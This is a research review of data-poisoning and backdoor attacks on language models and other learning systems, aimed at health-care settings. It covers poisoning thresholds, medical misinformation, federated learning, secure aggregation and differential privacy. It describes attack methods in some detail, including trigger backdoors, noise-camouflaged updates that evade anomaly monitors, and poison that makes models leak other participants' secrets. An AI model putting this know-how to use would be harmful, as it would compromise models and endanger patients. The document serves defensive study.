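In the largest experiment so far, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the training data, at least for simple backdoors in language models. Several smaller experiments from 2026 don't fit that result, and their results conflict on whether extra clean data helps or hurts the attacker.

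### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so the attack looked less practical as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich.

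The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). As is usual, they trained larger models on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, to separate the effect of more clean data from the effect of a larger model. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

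The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise. Gibberish is much harder to predict than ordinary text, so the researchers could detect the backdoor by comparing how predictable the model's output was with and without the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not at any size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was about as effective on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

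Souly and colleagues then tested a second behaviour, in which the trigger made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of records a model processes before each update. An attacker who plants documents around the web would rarely get many of them into one batch.

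Both behaviours are easy to learn and measure. It's unclear whether a more complicated behaviour, such as missing one kind of tumour in one group of patients, would need the same number of records. The largest model in the experiment was also small. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is about 30 times larger, and the leading models of 2026 are probably larger still.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 records

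Few hospitals will train a language model from scratch. They are more likely to fine-tune one, which means training a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues tested a poisoning attack during fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 records to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

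The results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through the company's public service. The language-switching backdoor passed an 80% success rate somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. Those poisoned records made up 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

In formulas that the team fitted to the fine-tuning results, the poison needed for a given success rate grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a smaller dataset would need only very slightly less. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, had a much larger effect. Across the settings tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 20 and 90 poisoned records. A developer's ordinary technical choices can therefore matter more than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean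 data.

The team showed each record to the model only once during fine-tuning, whereas developers with little data often go through it several times. With 50 poisoned records, the model would then see a poisoned record several hundred times in total. The experiments don't establish whether repeating a poisoned record has as much effect as adding a new one, but if it does, scarcity helps the attacker indirectly.

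In a small independent experiment, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025, *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*) fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts. They used 1,100 synthetic alerts, including 100 malicious ones from a user called Alice that were falsely labelled "benign". Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. When trained on clean data, one model still dismissed 20% of those alerts and the other 71%.

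The poisoned models had an overall accuracy of 82.7%, compared with 96% and 86% after clean training. But a buyer would have no clean version for comparison, and would see only a large improvement over the untrained models, which scored about 18%. Karlsen and Eilertsen imagine this happening to a security team that keeps its data on its own machines, partly because of data sovereignty rules, and adopts a model that a stranger has fine-tuned. They didn't vary the size of the dataset, so their result is consistent with the claim that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant, but doesn't test it.

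### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

The backdoors in the 2025 experiments weren't very durable. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language switch slowly weakened. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with enough harmless records, the backdoor almost disappeared. They also simulated safety training by training poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and the same treatment brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

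This is good news for a hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own clean records, but later work makes it less reassuring. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn their models into assistants that operate a computer, and the backdoor survived. In the largest model (4 billion parameters), the trigger produced a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% in the smallest (0.6 billion). A different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model, so the backdoor's durability seems to depend heavily on the details of the attack.

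Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection for these results. That is 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in the earlier experiment's 250 documents. Some attacks still worked at 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier amount. But all of their models trained on the same quantity of text, so these results can't separate the effect of the amount of poison from the effect of its share of the data.

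### Experiments that contradict a constant number

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of a smaller dataset needing less poison. They tried to give a model a favourable attitude towards Catholicism, a topic they chose arbitrarily. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Poison made up 40% of both datasets, so halving the dataset halved the amount of poison required.

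The type of behaviour may explain the difference. Clean records almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to it. But ordinary records can shift a general attitude back towards neutral, and more of them have a stronger effect. If this explanation is right, scarcity matters little for rare triggers and more for attacks that shift a model's answers in general. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The 40% share is far higher than an outside attacker could normally reach.

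Souly and colleagues found an exception in their data. When they put the poison at the end of fine-tuning, it took less poison to compromise a model first trained on 1,000 harmless records than one first trained on 10,000. They have no good explanation for this. The exception disappears when the poison is spread evenly, which is also the more realistic case.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect, in which adding clean data made the attack stronger. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned records had no visible effect on a model with 8 billion parameters. After the researchers added 100,000 clean records of the same kind, the same poison made the model answer in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present.

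A simpler experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the mechanism. The researchers put a white mark on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then tested the mark on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and the model misread 9.8% of these as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 unmarked images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, the figure rose to 60.5%. In the first dataset, the model could learn to associate the wrong label with either the mark or the digits that carried it. In the larger dataset, most images of those digits had correct labels, so the mark was the better predictor of the wrong one.

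Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a formula for the fraction L of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q measures how closely the clean records resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same kind. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned records alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean records with q = 1 raises L to about 76%. If the added records are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it doesn't explain why a very large amount of poison worked without any clean data in one of the models tested.

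A shortage of clean data would protect the developer in this situation, but it also makes checking data in separate batches less reliable. Even if each of fifty hospitals trained a trial model on its own records and found nothing wrong, one hospital's records could still create a backdoor in a model trained on the pooled records. So far the evidence comes from small models and from poison that the researchers constructed.

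Other results suggest that the share of poisoned data still matters. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study of training on human preferences, in which a general backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. A large dataset can also have very few examples of one category, such as a rare cancer. *RPP* (2026) reports preliminary results in which poisoning 0.3% of an extremely unbalanced dataset gave a success rate above 95%.

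Systems that look up documents when answering a question are a separate case. *FORGE* (2026) reports that the effect of planted documents on an AI research assistant depends on their proportion among the documents it retrieves, so a fixed number does more damage in a smaller pool. A hospital chatbot that searches only a short list of approved documents could therefore be easier to mislead if someone got a false document onto the list. The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes attacks on document retrieval as often more pressing than poisoned training data.

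### Inspecting small and large datasets

If an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned records whatever the size of the dataset, those records are easier to find in a small one. If an inspector draws k records at random from a dataset in which a share p is poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned record is approximately 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 250 poisoned records, this formula gives the following results.

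| Records in the dataset | Share poisoned | Chance that 1,000 random records include poison | Records to draw for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | Almost certain | About 120 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 22% | About 12,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 0.025% | About 12 million |

An inspector needs to draw about 1.2% of the records whether the dataset holds 10,000 or a billion. One person could check the roughly 120 records drawn from the smaller dataset in a day or two, but checking the roughly 12 million from the larger one would take a large organisation, or software that might miss the poison.

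The table's figures apply only if the inspector recognises every poisoned record on sight. Gibberish after a strange phrase is easy to spot, but a clean-label image might look normal. If the inspector recognised only one poisoned record in a hundred, checking 1,000 records from the dataset of 10,000 would catch at least one about 22% of the time. That is the same rate as checking 1,000 records with perfect recognition from a dataset a hundred times larger. So the advantage of a small dataset can disappear if the poison is subtle. Switching to synthetic records doesn't necessarily help, because Draganov and colleagues found that poison in model-generated data survived the filters they tested.

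A small dataset gives the defender an advantage over a large one only if someone is allowed to inspect it. Privacy law may limit who can read medical records, and in federated learning the coordinator has no records to inspect.

The effect of a restriction also depends on which records it removes. In the Australian trial of consent forms, only 21% of mothers returned the opt-in form. If an archive kept 21% of its records, poisoned and genuine alike, about 50 of 250 poisoned records would remain. That might be too few, since 100 documents failed to poison the models in the pretraining experiment, although the threshold differs between models and attacks. But an insider who added records after the consent process, or marked them as consented, would lose none of them.

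### False medical information in training text

A medical model can give dangerous answers without any trigger if it has learned false information. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated planting such information in the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appeared more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of the collection's documents.

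The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with it. Models trained on the altered data gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects. When the team reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained false information.

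That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a clean model also makes medical mistakes and TechSpot doesn't report how many. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, calls the increase in the risk of medical harm at this level significant. It also says in its summary that the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because the LLaMA 2 figure in the press account is an estimate of what an attack would cost, and an outside team can't alter the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

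The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have no warning of the poisoning. Instruction tuning and more careful prompts didn't repair the models, whereas a small amount of extra training removed much of the effect of the simple language-switching backdoor.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 false articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the false articles still make up 0.001% of the training data, or 20 million tokens. If the constant number applied here, the attacker would need far fewer articles. But it may well not apply, because a larger collection also contains more accurate text about a drug to counteract the false claims. For the same reason, a model trained on very little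 reliable text about a rare disease might be easier to poison on that subject, though the experiment didn't test this.

The team also built a filter for the model's answers. It picks out medical terms and checks the relationships between them against a knowledge graph, a database of established facts such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone reports that the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, close to real time. That figure doesn't show how often the filter rejects correct answers, which would matter to doctors who use it all day. The filter also depends on the graph being accurate. Many facts in these graphs come from medical literature, and in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could corrupt the graphs with machine-written text.

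Other medical experiments have poisoned models during fine-tuning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* used real patient data and found that both open and commercial models were vulnerable across disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment. *SCOUT* (2025) planted backdoors in much smaller medical models. The attacks had success rates of 95 to 100% in three text classifiers and 31 to 100% in seven chatbots. The paper's proposed defence cut these rates to 25 to 44% in the classifiers and 0 to 52% in the chatbots, a substantial improvement but not enough for a hospital to rely on alone.

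These experiments show that attackers can poison medical models, but none of them compares small medical datasets with large ones. Abtahi and colleagues are therefore extrapolating when they apply small poison counts to hospital systems.

### Backdoors in face recognition

Face recognition was one of the first targets of backdoor research. In 2017, Xinyun Chen and colleagues at Berkeley showed that adding about 50 poisoned photographs to the training data could give a face-recognition model a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. One trigger was a pair of glasses. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model and no control over training beyond adding the photographs.

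An attacker could have controlled about 600 photographs in FaceScrub by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains, which is far more than fifty. But those photographs would have been spread over many people's names, and the attack needs poisoned examples labelled with the name of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. An insider who can add photographs and choose their labels could meet that requirement much more easily.

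Physical triggers are also less dependable than digital ones. In 2021, Emily Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers wearing everyday objects and used the pictures to poison face-recognition models. The attacks could be highly successful, but their success depended on where the object sat, because the models relied on certain facial features. Four defences that worked against digital triggers failed against the physical ones.

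The constant number remains a result about language models, because neither team set out to learn whether a smaller face dataset needs less poison. Face recognition may behave differently, since its datasets often have only a few dozen pictures of each person. Fifty extra pictures could outnumber the real ones of the person the attacker wants to impersonate, even if they were a tiny share of the whole dataset.

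### Cloaked photographs

Some people poison face-recognition training data to protect their privacy. Fawkes, a tool released in 2020 by the University of Chicago group behind Nightshade, makes small changes to a person's photographs before they post them. If a company trains a model on the altered pictures, the model learns a distorted version of the face and should fail to recognise the person in an ordinary photograph. The group reported protection rates above 95%, or above 80% when the company also had some unaltered pictures. The protection worked every time in their tests against commercial face-recognition services.

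Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues replied in 2021 that this protection wouldn't last. By then people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. A person who alters a photograph before posting it can't update the copies that companies have already collected, and the companies can keep those copies until newer models can defeat the changes. The researchers showed that newer recognition models did this with old pictures even when nobody had designed the models to do so. A company with access to the tool could also train a model to resist the changes, or detect the altered pictures.

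Cloaking therefore seems to be weak protection for individuals and a fairly small threat to developers. It affects only how a model recognises people who cloak their photographs, and developers who work with consenting participants should receive few cloaked photographs.

The same asymmetry could help a developer detect malicious poison. An attacker also has to commit to the altered records in advance, while the developer can recheck them years later with better detection tools, provided deletion rules such as BIPA's allow the records to be kept that long.

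## Theory and simulation: poisoning when the trainer cannot see the data

A developer can recheck old records only if it has them. In federated learning, it receives only the hospitals' model updates, and other privacy techniques hide these updates or add random noise to them. Most evidence on poisoning in these systems comes from mathematical proofs and from simulations in which researchers run all the participants, honest and malicious, on their own computers.

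### A round of federated learning

Training happens in rounds. The coordinator sends the current model to some or all participants. Each participant trains it on its own data and sends back the resulting changes to the model's parameters as its update. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more records, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

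*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Perhaps 10,000 of ten million phones take part in each round. The text messages stay on the phones, but the model updates the phones send can still reveal a lot. Some parameters change only if the owner typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words the owner typed. A hospital's updates might similarly reveal something about its patients.

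### How secure aggregation hides an update

The coordinator needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation gives it the sum and nothing else. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of them adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel when the coordinator adds the updates up. With three hospitals and a single parameter, it might look like this:

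| Hospital | True change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50, +20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | −50, +35 | −8 |
| C | −2 | −20, −35 | −57 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the real protocol, the masks make every possible number equally likely, so the coordinator learns nothing from the 74 beyond what the sum reveals. Participants also give each other pieces of their secret keys beforehand, so that if one drops out halfway, the others can help the coordinator remove the masks that no longer cancel.

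Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 users and about a million parameters, each user sends 1.73 times as much data as without masking. *LightSecAgg* (2021) reports that removing the masks of users who drop out is a major bottleneck when there are many users. It would probably be manageable for fifty hospitals.

Suppose hospital C is malicious and replaces its true change of −2 with 400. It sends 345 after masking, and the coordinator gets a sum of 411. That looks suspicious, but the coordinator can't tell which hospital caused it. If C had chosen 12 instead, the sum would have been 23, which might not look suspicious.

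*SAFELearning* (2021) warns that masking lets an attacker submit any false parameters, and *CQSA* (2026) warns that it limits the coordinator's ability to detect misbehaviour. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the original protocol to protect users from a prying coordinator, and its security guarantees assume that every user follows it honestly, so this weakness is outside the protocol's scope rather than a mistake in it.

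### What a coordinator can catch by looking

Simulations by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Your Privacy My Cloak* give an idea of how much protection the coordinator loses. The simulations had 120 participants, of whom 30 took part in each round. Six of the 30 were malicious, and half of each malicious participant's data carried a backdoor trigger. Honest participants added random noise to their updates for privacy, but in this version of the attack the malicious ones didn't.

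With no defence, the backdoor worked on 99.95% of test images in a dataset of handwritten digits. DeepSight, a defence that examines each update for unusual effects on the model's behaviour, removed 96% of the malicious updates and almost none of the benign ones, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 10.7%.

A coordinator that uses secure aggregation can't run a defence like DeepSight, because it can't access the separate updates. Li and colleagues didn't simulate secure aggregation, but their runs without a defence are probably a fair guide to what would happen. In those runs, two malicious participants out of 30 were enough for an attack success rate of 88.9%.

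### Checking an update without seeing it

Cryptographers have tried to give the coordinator some of this protection back. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing the number. The usual statement is that the update's overall size does not exceed a limit. If the limit in the three-hospital example were 10, C couldn't send 400, but it could send 10, moving the sum from 9 to 21, and do the same in every round. A size limit therefore slows an attacker but does not show what the model would learn from the update.

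These proofs require a lot of resources because a model has so many parameters. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), each participant sends a commitment for every parameter, which fixes the parameter's value without revealing it. A commitment is commonly 32 bytes, eight times the size of an ordinary 4-byte parameter.

*Armadillo* (2025) describes a more efficient, approximate proof in which an honest participant needs 2.7 attempts on average. But an update can exceed the limit, possibly by a wide margin, and still pass, so the protocol can't rely on this proof alone. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) avoids a separate proof for each parameter and claims to reduce communication and verification overhead.

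A limit on each participant also offers little protection if one attacker can pose as many participants. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* suggests a type of signature that shows when two submissions come from the same participant, without identifying the participant.

Some schemes check more than the size of an update. In *SLVR* (2025), several parties jointly compute on hidden updates. They reject any update much larger than that round's median, and they use data from other participants to compare the accuracy of each participant's model with that of the previous round's model. The accuracy check requires running the model repeatedly inside the joint computation, which is much slower than running it normally. It would probably catch an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but it could easily miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model performs normally on clean data.

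*ByzSFL* (2025) reduces the computation required by having participants assess their own updates with ordinary arithmetic and then prove that they did so correctly. The assessment follows an existing defence that gives more weight to updates pointing in the same direction as a trusted one.

The coordinator may itself be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) finds that a malicious coordinator can learn enough from the sums alone to plant a backdoor in a question-answering model. Cryptographic protocols can verify the coordinator's work, but they remain resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters.

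Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, propose a faster check. One participant plants a harmless backdoor in its own update and looks for it in the combined model. If the backdoor is missing, the coordinator may have dropped or altered the update. Later training erases the backdoor. Qin and colleagues report that the method is more than 1,000 times faster than cryptographic checks on ResNet-18, a small image model. It works only if a single participant can plant a backdoor under secure aggregation, so it also illustrates the poisoning problem.

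### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

To limit how much any one record can change a model, developers who use differential privacy usually cap each record's influence at every training step and then add random noise. Because of the noise, the same data could produce many different models, so the guarantee is about probabilities. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets A and B that differ in one record,

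P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

M is the training procedure and S is any set of outcomes, for example all the models that miss the tumour in a particular scan. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means a stricter guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure, set to zero below.

The definition covers one changed record, but it can be extended to k changed records by applying it once for each. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.1, and training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that misses the tumour.

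| Poisoned records | Highest possible chance of missing the tumour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 70 or more | No limit (the bound exceeds 100%) |

Ten poisoned records can therefore do very little. For 250, the number of documents that was enough to plant a backdoor in the language-model experiments, the factor is about 72 billion. The attack might still fail, but the bound no longer limits its chance of success. To keep that chance below 1% with 250 poisoned records, ε would have to be about 0.009.

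Developers rarely use budgets that strict, because the noise makes the model less accurate. Li and colleagues used an ε of 5 in some of their main tests and 20 in others. At 5, a single poisoned record raises the limit in the example to 15%, and two remove it. At these budgets, the formal guarantee offers almost no protection against poisoning, though differential privacy may still weaken an attack in practice.

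The bound depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share, so a smaller dataset doesn't weaken it. But the same noise harms the model more when there are fewer honest records to average it out. A hospital with little data would therefore be tempted to choose a looser privacy budget, which would weaken its protection against poisoning.

The guarantee also assumes that whoever adds the noise is honest. If a technician alters ten scans at an honest hospital, the hospital's software still caps the scans' influence and adds noise, but a malicious hospital that controls its own software can skip both steps.

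### Noise as camouflage

When the malicious participants skipped the ordinary privacy noise, their backdoor attack on the handwritten digits was stronger, but DeepSight could more easily tell their updates from honest ones.

Li and colleagues designed an attack that avoids this trade-off. The malicious participants choose their noise jointly, so that each update looks like an honest participant's noisy update but the noise cancels when the coordinator adds the updates together. The masks in secure aggregation cancel in essentially the same way.

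Across four image and text datasets and six defences, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Malicious participants who added ordinary noise succeeded 57.5% of the time, and those who added none 51.9%. Some defences helped the attackers. In one test on the handwritten digits, Krum, which discards the updates that differ most from the rest, kept 97% of the malicious updates but only 42% of the honest ones.

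The attack has limits. With only two malicious participants, one defence caught nearly all of their updates on the digits, because each one's noise was the exact opposite of the other's. In these tests, weaker privacy also made poisoning easier to detect. When the researchers raised the privacy budget from 5 to 10, there was less noise to hide the malicious updates, and three of the six defences brought the attack's success on the digits below 15%.

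A fifth of the participants is also a lot, since ten of the fifty hospitals would have to collude and take part in the same rounds. Still, this is good evidence that differential privacy can make federated learning less resistant to backdoors, although earlier research had suggested that it makes it more resistant. The countermeasures that Li and colleagues tried all reduced either accuracy or privacy.

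### Certificates for a particular model

Differential privacy gives a worst-case guarantee for every possible dataset, which is one reason it requires so much noise. Sosnin and colleagues instead calculate what poisoning could do to one particular model trained on one particular dataset. At each training step, their method computes a range for every parameter that includes any value an attacker could have caused. After the last step, it checks whether any model within those ranges would give a different answer on a particular input, such as a scan. If none would, the attack cannot change that answer.

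The method covers attackers who remove a limited number of records, alter them slightly, or replace them with anything. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the training but can't change the order of the data, the model's starting point or the training settings.

A failed certificate doesn't mean an attack would work, because the ranges may be much wider than necessary. Simple ranges are quick to compute but become loose, and computing the most precise ones quickly becomes impractical as models grow. The calculation also uses the actual training records, so a coordinator in federated learning couldn't do it alone.

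Voting provides another kind of certificate. Suppose each of the fifty hospitals trains its own model, and 40 models classify a scan as cancerous while 10 don't. A poisoned record can affect only the model that trained on it, so an attacker with 14 records can change at most 14 votes, which still leaves a majority of 26 to 24. A malicious hospital controls only one vote, however many records it alters. However, each model learns from only one hospital's scans, which may be too few.

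### When people randomise their own answers

In standard differential privacy, a trusted collector gathers the true records and adds noise. In local differential privacy, each person randomises their own answer before sending it, so they don't have to trust the collector. Google, Apple and Microsoft have used the local form to gather statistics from Chrome, iOS and Windows 10, according to *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

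This gives fake users far more influence than honest ones. In the simplest scheme, with d possible answers, each person reports their true answer with probability p and each of the other answers with probability q:

p = e^ε / (e^ε + d − 1)

q = 1 / (e^ε + d − 1)

With 100 possible answers and an ε of 1, p is 2.67% and q is 0.98%. An honest person therefore reports their true answer less than 3% of the time, so any single report reveals very little.

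The collector then has to correct for the noise. If m of n people truly hold some answer, the expected number of reports of it is mp + (n − m)q. Setting this equal to the actual number of reports, C, and solving for m gives the estimate:

m = (C − nq) / (p − q)

Since p − q is about 0.0169, the correction multiplies every report by about 59. A fake user who always reports the chosen answer raises both C and n by one, which adds (1 − q) / (p − q), or 58.6, to the estimate. An honest person who holds that answer adds 1 on average.

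In a survey of a million people, 1,000 such fake users could make it appear that about 59,000 people hold an answer that nobody holds. The typical random error in that estimate is about 6,000, so the false result would look convincing.

This effect depends heavily on the scheme. Zhan and colleagues recommend the simple scheme only for short lists, up to about ten answers when ε is 1. For longer lists they recommend two others, whose probabilities give about 3.2 in the same formula instead of 58.6. But in those schemes a single fake report can raise many answers at once.

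Zhan and colleagues study attackers who want to change a ranking, such as a list of the most common diagnoses. These attackers need only enough fake users to push an answer past the one ranked above it, so they concentrate on answers separated by the smallest gaps.

Existing defences include detecting fake users and estimating what the results would have been without them. Zhan and colleagues found these highly effective against attacks that simply inflate an answer's count, but not against attacks on rankings. Other researchers have designed schemes in which people prove cryptographically that they followed the protocol. A fake user forced by such a proof to randomise properly would add 1 to the count on average instead of 59, but could still lie about their answer, as anyone can in an ordinary survey.

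### Poison that exposes other people's records

Poisoning can also undermine the privacy that federated learning is supposed to protect. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious participant could make a shared language model memorise secrets in another participant's data, such as social security numbers. The attacker never sees the secrets and knows only what kind of record contains them. The poison makes the model treat similar but false values as unlikely, so when an honest participant trains on the real value, the model memorises it.

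One of the ten participants was malicious and targeted 100 secrets. When given the surrounding text, the nine models tested would reveal between 0 and 7% of the secrets at least half the time without poisoning, and between 83 and 100% with it. Poisoning hardly changed the models' scores on six standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the attack.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers created the secrets themselves, and each participant went through its data ten times per round for 80 rounds, which encourages memorisation. In the main tests, the coordinator used plain averaging with no defence. Secure aggregation probably wouldn't have helped, because the attacker only has to send a malicious update and then query the finished model.

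Differential privacy stopped the model from producing the secret directly. Al Mamun and colleagues say they can get around this with a second technique, which measures how well the model predicts many candidate values and picks the one that stands out most from its neighbours. Their results don't really support this claim. The true secret ranked first only when the noise was so low that ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. With an ε of 10, it was among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50. However, the model predicted text very poorly at that setting, so the test doesn't show that a useful model can be protected this way. The test also covered only one small model and one secret.

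### Deletion requests

The right to erasure gives an attacker another possible way to poison a model. Someone could contribute two sets of records, one that plants a backdoor and one that cancels it out. A model trained on both would pass its tests. If the attacker then withdrew consent for the second set, the developer would have to delete it, and retraining on the remaining data could activate the backdoor. Screening requests would be a difficult way to prevent this, since people don't have to explain why they are withdrawing consent.

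The risk depends partly on how the developer removes a record's influence from the model, a process called unlearning. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, distinguishes exact unlearning, which removes the influence completely, from approximate methods that only reduce it. Exact unlearning would remove the influence of the records that cancel the poison, so complying fully with the deletion request could give the attacker what they wanted. One approximate method trains the model on copies of the record with random wrong labels, which is similar to poisoning.

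A common form of exact unlearning divides the data among several models that vote, and retrains only the models that used the deleted record. Dividing the data also limits how many votes a planted set of records can affect. Sosnin and colleagues' certificates also cover removed records, so a developer could check in advance whether deleting a few records would change a particular answer. The simplest precaution is to retest the model after each deletion, although ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger.

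### Which techniques limit poisoning

| Technique | Effect on poisoning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Hides malicious updates | Safe only if participants are honest |
| Proofs of an update's size | Limit what each participant can do in a round | The attacker can't pose as many participants |
| Differential privacy applied by a trusted trainer | Limits the effect of a few poisoned records | A strict budget and few poisoned records |
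| Differential privacy applied by participants | Limits poisoned records at honest participants, but can hide malicious updates | Participants really add the noise |
| Local differential privacy | Multiplies the influence of fake users | The collector can exclude fake users or verify the randomising |

For the fifty hospitals, the choice depends on whom they distrust. If the main worry is a technician who alters a handful of scans, differential privacy with a strict privacy budget offers real protection, and the hospitals can apply it themselves. If an entire hospital might be malicious, the coordinator needs to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. Proofs about hidden updates can partly replace inspection, but the properties they can check without heavy computation, such as an update's size, do not distinguish a carefully made backdoor from honest training.

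## Scenario analysis: whether privacy rules delay detection in health care

The design of secure aggregation prevents a coordinator from inspecting updates. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law similarly makes ordinary patient records harder to inspect, because it discourages hospitals from making the comparisons that would reveal poisoned data. Their "privacy regulation paradox" is probably the most direct argument that privacy rules make poisoning harder to detect, but it relies on hypothetical scenarios and estimated delays.

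### Eight scenarios and their grades

Abtahi and colleagues selected 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025, noted how many poisoned records the attacks needed and how often the attacks worked, and considered what similar attacks might look like in hospitals. They didn't carry out any attacks themselves. In most of their scenarios, the attacker is an insider, such as a research coordinator, who can add records as part of the job but can't access the model's code or the training machines.

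They gave priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks with measured success rates. This is a sensible way to find out what is possible, but it would tend to leave out studies in which poisoning failed, so it is a poor way to estimate how often an attack would work in practice.

They also graded their confidence in each scenario. A high grade means health care studies directly support the scenario, a medium grade means studies in related fields support it, and a low grade means it is an extrapolation with significant uncertainty. None of the eight scenarios received a high grade.

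| Scenario | Estimated time to detection | Main reason for the delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology model misses disease in some groups | 6–12 months | Effects blend in with routine retraining | Medium |
| Language model gives biased drug advice | 6–12 months | Looks like normal clinical variation | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler favours some providers | 3–6 months | Looks like efficient scheduling | Medium |
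| Compromised hospital in a shared training network | Over 1 year | Source is hard to trace among many institutions | Medium |
| False patient histories | Over 1 year, or never | Privacy law protects the records, which look genuine | Low |
| Biased organ allocation | 3–5 years | Few patients, slow outcomes, ethical limits on testing | Low |
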